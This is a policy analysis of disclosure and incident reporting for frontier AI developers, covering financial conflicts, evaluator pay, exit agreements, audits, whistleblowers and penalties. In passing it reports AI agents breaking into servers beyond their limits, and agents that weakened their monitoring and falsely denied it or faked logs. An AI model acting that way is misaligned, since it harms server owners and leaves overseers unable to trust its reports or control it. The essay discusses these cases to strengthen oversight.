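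Moini wants large private developers to file reports that include accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. Moini argues that frontier models are becoming part of the economy's basic infrastructure faster than any comparable private company's products have, and that the public knows less about their developers than about a regional bank. This is a response to the objection that Cargill and Mars have been huge private companies for decades without their silence doing much damage. American law treats registration and listing separately, so a developer could be required to file accounts without listing its shares on an exchange.

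The comparison with a bank is persuasive for safety as well as for economics. Depositors want to know if a bank is short of money, partly because a desperate bank takes bigger risks. A developer about to run out of cash may likewise be tempted to cut testing. Its accounts would show the shortage, but not whether it had cut testing.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that companies should disclose. They propose limiting how much money a company can raise privately before it has to report, and requiring annual reports to cover dependence on suppliers of models, chips and cloud services. The breaches of 2026 suggest that the contrast between competition and rogue models is too sharp. Agents that ignore their limits are themselves a risk, and commercial pressure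 can affect how carefully a developer contains them.

Companies object that rivals could use the data to undercut prices, learn when a contract ends or lure away staff. This worry is reasonable for prices, delivery dates and individual salaries, but much weaker for annual revenue, cash and total commitments. Anthropic has now published all three while competing with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Companies could disclose sensitive terms only to the regulator. The public would learn, for example, that an investor's funding depends on a revenue target, but not what the target is.

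### Money for outside evaluators

Readers can trust an outside evaluator's report more if the evaluator would not lose money by criticizing the developer. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer may lose that income by publishing a harsh report. Free computing credits create a similar dependence. METR's investigators disclosed that they had used free OpenAI credits to study the Hugging Face breach, so readers can decide whether that matters. Owning shares in the developer is worse than either, because the evaluator loses money if the report makes the share price fall.

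In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark; Epoch AI's contract had barred it from doing so earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. This does not prove that the score was wrong, and FrontierMath measures ability, not safety. But readers needed to know about the funding to judge the benchmark, and without that knowledge they had been treating it as independent.

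Financial auditors work under stricter rules. In the United States they may not own shares in the companies they audit, and listed companies must publish what they pay their auditor, broken down into fees for the audit, related work, tax advice and everything else. The breakdown matters because an accounting firm might audit a client less strictly if that client also buys lucrative advice. AI evaluators also sell other services, such as training data or consulting, so a developer should publish the same breakdown of what it pays its evaluators.

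AI developers could report every payment, credit or share they give to an evaluator, and the evaluator could correct mistakes. The Open Payments system in the United States works this way for doctors. Makers of drugs and medical devices report what they give to doctors, including meals, travel, consulting fees and shares. The government gives doctors 45 days to dispute an entry and then publishes the payments under their names. Because the companies report the payments, the system does not depend on doctors to disclose them.

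Disclosing who pays evaluators may not be enough to make their reports accurate. In Gujarat, factories openly paid their own auditors, and the auditors wrote false reports until Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid them. A central fund, financed by a levy on developers, would make a similar change for AI evaluators.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, showed that disclosure can even increase bias. Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar briefly from a distance, then received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the people they advised knew this.

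| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Advisers suggested values $4 higher when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was hidden. Guessers who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, guessing $6.10 below the suggestion on average, compared with $3.40 for those who did not know. But this extra $2.70 discount did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, so the guessers who knew about the conflict were less accurate and earned less than those who did not.

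The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount what they say, and because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. A 2011 follow-up by the same team found support for both explanations. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. For AI, that favours publishing an assessment by someone with no stake in the company next to the developer's own.

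Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure does less harm or helps. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) found the same harm among inexperienced players, but it weakened when players gained experience and advisers had a reputation to protect. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias if people could punish their advisers. In experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they knew they would have to disclose it.

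These later experiments are closer to a frontier developer's situation than the single encounter in the coin study, because the developer has a reputation and a regulator can punish the company. But outsiders judging a frontier model are still like the people in the coin study who saw the jar from a distance. If they learn that a reviewer owns $6 million in shares, they cannot work out how much to discount the reviewer's opinion. Disclosure is therefore more useful when it leads a company to remove a conflict of interest than when readers have to adjust for it.

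### What happened when doctors and managers had to disclose

Open Payments has run long enough for researchers to test the effects of disclosure outside the laboratory. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda (2021) estimated that disclosure reduced companies' monthly payments to doctors by about 2% on average, and by less for the doctors who had received the most. An earlier study by the same team found that a Massachusetts disclosure law led doctors to prescribe fewer branded drugs in three classes, apparently because they began to watch their own behaviour.

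Patients were supposed to benefit most from the information, but they made little use of it. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2019 that national disclosure had not made people more likely to know whether their own doctor had taken money. They also found that trust in doctors fell, even among patients whose doctors had taken none. The public is just as unlikely to study disclosures about the pay of AI safety staff. Regulators, journalists and rival companies would read them, and there are few enough frontier developers that they could read them all.

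Disclosing pay may also lead executives to demand as much as their peers. Alexandre Mas found that chief executives' pay did not fall after American companies had to start publishing it in the 1930s, and if anything rose. But when California made cities post their managers' pay online in 2010, top managers' pay fell by about 7% relative to cities that had already published it, and their resignation rate rose by 75%. The effect seems to depend on who reads the figures, because voters resented high pay while company boards used it as a benchmark.

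Higher salaries at AI companies would be a minor problem for safety, but it would be a bigger problem if reviewers used published pay figures to negotiate for more equity. A standard can reduce that risk by requiring companies to publish the percentage of pay that comes as equity and to report exact amounts below executive level only to the regulator.

Investors and insurers are another possible audience. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standard disclosures would help markets reward safer companies. They describe an investment's value to a cautious investor as

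RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose investors expect a model to earn $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $4 billion, and λ is 0.5. They value it at $8 billion. If a disclosure makes them raise the standard deviation to $10 billion, the value falls to $5 billion, and the company has a reason to reduce the risk.

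But like the materiality test, this approach mostly ignores harm to outsiders, because E(X) covers only the investors' own returns.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people concerned about AI risk have proposed a more direct remedy, which is to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash, with no shares, so that a warning would not reduce the value of their own pay. Anthropic already applies this principle to the trustees who elect most of its board, and calls these trustees "financially disinterested".

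Cost used to be a serious objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares, since young companies pay in shares partly because they are short of cash. This objection is much weaker now for the largest developers. Replacing $1 million a year in shares with cash for each of 200 evaluators would cost a company $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

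One objection to paying evaluators without equity is that a warning is more believable from someone who loses money by giving it. When an evaluator with $6 million in shares says that a launch should wait, colleagues know the evaluator means it. Engineers may also come to see evaluators who are paid differently as outsiders and take their warnings less seriously. Both concerns are real, but they apply only when an evaluator speaks up, and equity probably makes that rarer. A company could get most of the same credibility by agreeing before the tests which results will stop a launch.

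Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would not remove every incentive. They still want to keep their jobs and please the managers who set their salaries, and many already own shares from earlier years. Swapping those shares for a diversified fund when they are appointed would help. American officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can defer the capital gains tax if they reinvest in such a fund, and Congress could offer AI evaluators the same deferral.

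The proposal also doesn't cover the executives who receive the evaluators' warning. If the chief executive owns $25 billion in shares and can overrule the evaluators, paying the evaluators in cash protects the quality of their assessment but not the chief executive's decision. Executives will still own shares, so disclosure matters more for them than for the evaluators.

### Exit agreements and silence

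Equity can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Dean Ball, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

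OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back theirs and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees less openly, because it decided who could take part in the occasional share sales it arranged. Private shares are hard to sell otherwise, so a former employee who annoyed the company might keep the shares but be unable to sell them.

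These agreements are the clearest case for disclosing financial incentives. Outsiders had treated former employees' silence as weak evidence that nothing was wrong, without knowing that some of those employees stood to lose large sums by speaking. Publication also led OpenAI to change its policy within a week of the first article.

Anthropic has used similar terms to OpenAI's. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would stop using them. Rijo reports that, under the exhibits to Anthropic's 2026 filing, employees who join a competitor lose their special voting shares. Those shares have no economic value, so the employees lose influence but not money.

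A transparency standard should require companies to publish every form they routinely ask departing staff to sign, along with the consequences of refusing. This would not reveal trade secrets, which companies have legitimate reasons to protect. The standard should also ban any term that takes away earned equity, or the chance to sell it, because someone criticised the company or spoke to a regulator. Disclosure alone would be a poor remedy, because people who give in to the threat of losing equity stay silent even when the threat is public.

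### The minimum disclosures

Developers would disclose sensitive details in the list below only to the regulator (whichever authority receives their incident reports) where the regulator can use them as well as the public could. They would update the list once a year, and within 30 days of any major change.

| Level | What the developer discloses | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Salary, bonus and current value of equity for each executive, founder or director who can approve, stop or overrule a decision on a model | Public |
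| Individuals | For safety reviewers as a group of at least ten: the share of pay in cash and in equity, and what a 10% fall in the share price would cost as a multiple of salary | Public |
| Individuals | The same figures for each reviewer, and for groups smaller than ten | Regulator only |
| Individuals | Any bonus that depends on a launch date, revenue or the number of incidents | Public by job title; amounts below executive level to the regulator only |
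| Individuals | Share sales by executives between the discovery of a reportable incident and its publication | Public |
| Individuals | Standard exit agreements and what happens to the equity of anyone who refuses to sign | Public |
| Company | Audited annual accounts, including cash, debt and revenue | Public |
| Company | Spending commitments by year, and how much the company cannot cancel | Public |
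| Company | Any customer, supplier or investor that provides more than 10% of revenue, computing power or funding | Public |
| Company | Any contract in which money depends on a launch, a revenue target or a model's capabilities | Existence public; prices and targets to the regulator only |
| Evaluators | Fees, computing credits, equity and other business from the developer over the past three years | Public |
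| Evaluators | The share of the evaluator's total income that comes from the developer | Public in bands; exact share to the regulator only |

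## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

Outsiders can check much of what a company discloses about its finances and who controls it. Auditors examine its accounts, and corporate filings show who sits on its board. Incidents are harder to check because the developer often holds the only full record of what its agents did.

Incident reporting can fail in three ways. A developer may file a false report, for example by stating that its agent never opened a server's files when it did. It may file an incomplete one, leaving out a fact or a whole incident it knows about. Or it may report nothing because nobody at the company noticed the incident.

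Whoever checks a disclosure has to catch false statements by comparing them with the original records, and omissions by finding out what the developer knew. Neither check works for an incident the developer never detected, because even a completely honest developer would have nothing to disclose. To find those incidents, someone has to search the logs again or hear from the people affected.

OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one because it did not cover a set of transcripts. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring falsely denied doing so, and a developer that copied such a denial into a report would mislead the regulator in good faith.

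The table gives a rough judgement of how well four checks work against each failure.

| Check | False report | Known incident left out | Incident nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Good, if they saw the records | Good | Poor, though staff can warn that monitoring is weak |
| Independent audits | Good, with access to original logs | Fair | Fair, if auditors test the monitoring |
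| Victims and researchers | Fair: they can contradict the developer's account | Fair | Often the only source |
| Regulators' demands for documents | Good | Good, once the regulator suspects something | Poor |

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Estimating how many incidents go unreported requires a second record to compare with the reports a regulator receives. Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, are a well-studied example. Pilots, mechanics and others report them to an FAA database, but an airport may also keep its own list. If half the collisions on the airport's list are also in the FAA's database, the database probably contains about half of all collisions at that airport.

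Wei and Heim cite wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer's estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. But according to Avionics Today (2015), Dolbeer's 2015 report for the FAA put the figure at 47% for 2009 to 2013, up from 42% for the previous five years.

The two figures may cover different aircraft. Dolbeer, Begier and colleagues report in *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2023* that commercial aircraft accounted for 87% of reported collisions in 2023. Both figures could be right if that share was similar a decade earlier and private and other non-commercial pilots reported only about 11% of their collisions. A reporting rate for AI incidents would be just as easy to misread unless its publisher stated which developers and incidents it covered.

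A rise in reports can mean that reporting has improved. AIN (2015) reports that recorded collisions between aircraft and wildlife increased 6.2-fold between 1990 and 2013, while collisions that damaged the aircraft fell by 21% from their peak in 2000. The average weight of the birds in the database also fell by 64% between 2000 and 2023, which Dolbeer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people now report more collisions with small birds, which rarely do damage. An AI regulator could look for a similar pattern, since a developer that reports only serious break-ins is probably missing the trivial ones, and perhaps some serious ones too.

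Dolbeer's 2015 report concluded that reporting did not need to be compulsory, because the FAA already received enough reports to follow national trends. With more than 11,000 collisions reported a year, the trend can be clear even if thousands are missing. That conclusion does not carry over to frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and a single missing report may deprive the others of a warning.

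Hospitals miss far more incidents. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients. To find these events, doctors reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on them. For about 62% of the events, staff had not thought the event was reportable. For about another 25%, staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time. A clearer definition could reduce the first group, but a bigger fine for not reporting would do little to get reports from staff who didn't realise they had anything to report.

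The closest evidence for AI comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In the generative AI services, people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Chen and colleagues explain that many of the monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service, and that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

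The 38.3% leaves out every incident that neither people nor monitors noticed, so it does not measure the rate of under-reporting. Most of the incidents were also cases of poor performance or failed deployment. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot stops answering, but a server's owner may never notice that an agent has read the files on it. So for agents, a low share of reports from people might mean that outsiders are missing incidents rather than that the monitors are good.

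A regulator could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists, as in aviation. Suppose a developer reports 12 break-ins by its agents in a year. Victims and researchers separately report five, three of which are also on the developer's list. The developer found 60% of the cases that others found, so a rough estimate of the total is 12 divided by 0.6, or 20. This is a better guess than 12, but five cases are a tiny sample, and the estimate will be too low if conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

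### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose a false or incomplete report because they may have seen the original logs. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against some of them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't need proof, but they must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

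SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. If an OpenAI safety engineer had told Services Australia about the Medicare breach in August 2026, before the company did, SB 53 would not have protected the engineer, because it doesn't cover reports to foreign agencies. Even a report to the attorney general might not have qualified, since the breach was almost certainly not a critical safety incident. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors or most other staff, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities.

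A standard should protect everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and should cover warnings they give to parties harmed by an AI agent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close part of the gap by protecting employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or legal violations. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights, which matters because exit agreements once threatened former employees' equity.

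SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Internal channels matter because people tend to try them first. About three-quarters of award recipients in the SEC's whistleblower programme had initially raised their concerns inside their organisation.

In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups and scholars called on AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and data on how well they worked. At the time, OpenAI was the only major developer that had published its policy. These policies mostly set out procedures and legal guarantees, so publishing them reveals little to rivals. The data would be more revealing, because it would show how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them left within a year. If a company with thousands of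 employees recorded no concerns, its staff probably didn't know about the reporting channel or didn't trust it.

An employee who reports an incident may have seen only part of it and misunderstood it, so a regulator should treat the tip as a reason to ask for the records rather than as proof.

### Independent audits

Auditors can investigate without waiting for someone to come forward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. Four "AI Assurance Levels" would indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

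At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditing would be continuous, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

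For incident reports, the first two levels differ greatly. An AAL-1 auditor can compare a report with the logs the developer hands over, but is unlikely to discover an incident the developer left out. An AAL-2 auditor could also read internal alerts and interview staff to check whether the company had reported every incident it knew about, although a company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed.

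Auditors need a different test for incidents that nobody noticed. If one agent run in 100,000 contains a break-in, an auditor who reads 10,000 runs at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Planting simulated incidents would work better. If an auditor adds 50 simulated break-ins to the logs without warning the monitoring team, and the team catches 40, the monitoring probably misses about a fifth of such incidents. The real figure could be higher, because an agent may hide a real break-in better than the auditor hides the simulated ones.

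An audit also goes out of date when the developer changes its models or software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. To keep auditors independent, they would require disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

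There are not yet enough qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI systems and could gain work from an audit requirement. Their proposal is still reasonable. Developers already let financial auditors and security testers see confidential material, so secrecy justifies controlling an auditor's access but not refusing it.

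### Victims and researchers

Often only outsiders can reveal an incident that the developer has not noticed. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others. Overlapping reports also let an agency compare accounts of the same incident. In 2023 the FAA received more than one type of report for 17% of wildlife collisions.

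A victim may see only odd traffic from a cloud provider's address and be unable to tell whether it came from a criminal or a frontier developer's agent. Researchers also need evidence they can examine. The German wiki had a public edit history, but most servers an agent might enter have no comparable public record.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, companies that build on their models, and other third parties a clear way to report incidents, and keep the documentation for at least five years. An American standard could copy these requirements. Developers would then have no excuse for not knowing about an incident that newspapers had already covered.

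### What regulators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI developers had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

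The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that its test agents had no internet access while internal emails showed that staff knew otherwise, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive. Subpoenas are therefore a good check on false statements and deliberate omissions. But the FTC has to suspect something before it sends one, and subpoenaed documents can't reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

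The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Because they would already be there when something went wrong, the evaluators could ask about an alert on the day it appeared. Inspectors who spend years at one company may grow too sympathetic to it, which is why the NRC limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

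### Penalties

The table gives the maximum penalties in the texts of three laws.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | A large developer's failure to report an incident, false statements, or breach of its own safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A large developer's failure to file required reports, or false statements |
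| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of the developer's duties, or giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |

California bans "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer misled by an agent's faked logs could probably rely on that exemption. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents in California, but the fine applies only to large ones.

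Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it took in revenue equal to California's maximum fine about every eight minutes. Maximum fines for 20 violations would total less than three hours' revenue. The EU's limit is 3% of annual turnover, which at that quarter's pace would be about $2 billion, or 12% of the quarter's revenue. But the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the limit lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion.

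A small fine does little to encourage honesty when the chance of discovery is low. Suppose a developer finds an incident that would cost it $20 million in lawsuits and repairs if it became public, and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering it. Reporting the incident would cost the full $20 million. With a $1 million fine for concealment, staying quiet would have an expected cost of 5% of $21 million, or $1.05 million. The fine would have to be $380 million to make the two costs equal. If better whistleblower protection and audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a $20 million fine would be enough. Better checks may therefore do more than bigger fines, although companies also care about their reputations and about obeying the law.

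Heavy penalties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. A fine for failing to report applies only to incidents that a developer has found, so it doesn't encourage the developer to look for more. A developer that could be sued or fined over old incidents also has a reason to stop looking.

The largest penalties should therefore be for concealing an incident or lying about it, and should rise with the company's revenue. A developer that skips a required search of its logs should pay a substantial fine, even if the search would have found nothing. One that searches properly, finds an old incident and reports it promptly should face no penalty for the delay, though it would still owe compensation to anyone it harmed. A safe harbour for near misses would give developers another reason to search and report.

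### How companies and countries score

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 incident-reporting indicator covers eight developers. The institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it lists legal duties to report illegal content to the authorities, but acknowledges that these duties have no direct link to catastrophic risks. The indicator records findings but gives no numerical scores.

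It did find some narrower commitments. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Z.ai told the institute that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live emergency drill in the past year.

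"No information found" means only that the institute found nothing public, and a company may have good procedures that it hasn't published. Z.ai's answers come from the company's own survey response, so they may overstate what it does. The findings are also more than a year old. Since then, California's reporting law has taken effect and OpenAI has published its disclosure framework.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries on 22 indicators. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, compared with about two-thirds for setting and updating standards. To qualify on incident reporting, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published evidence since 2024 that officials had received or handled a specific incident. Countries with only a channel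 or only a law were placed in a lower tier.

This is a better test than counting laws because it requires evidence, but a country can pass it with one incident. A country whose officials handled one case and missed 50 could score as well as one whose officials caught them all. The researchers relied on public information and counted missing evidence as a "No", so secretive governments may score worse than they deserve. EU laws count for each of the three member states in the sample, and state laws can count for the United States. The World Internet Conference itself warns against using the results to rank countries. Contributors to the report included AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which have an interest in how their country appears.

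The data also ends on 31 August 2026, ten days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. Nobody could have predicted from Australia's public documents that the warning would sit unread in an inbox until the next afternoon. Realistic drills would be a better way to test for such delays. A regulator could send a mock incident report and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

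### Whether California can verify what it receives

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply with SB 53. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may catch only the worst cases. ARI points to bills in Illinois and Michigan that included third-party audits. It also objects that a company could comply by publishing a framework under which it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis confirms that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures.

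Supporters see that restraint as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation, while rigid technical requirements would not. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues treats SB 53 as a first step and focuses on how California should implement it. They expect early decisions about how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials sort incoming reports to shape the system for years. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the state emergency office that receives the incident reports, which should help the office make those decisions.

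ARI is right about the law as written, while the Carnegie report mostly describes what California could build. The disagreement is partly about timing. A legislature has some reason to wait before prescribing safety practices, because nobody knows yet which ones work best. It has less reason to wait on verification, because an auditor doesn't need to know which practices work best to check whether an agent entered a server on the date the developer gave.

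ARI was also writing about a federal law, which would be much harder to amend than a state one. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the states, the lack of verification could last for years. California can fix its own law sooner. Its emergency office can already compare developers' reports with reports from the public, and the attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation. Routine audits of developers' logs would require a new state law.
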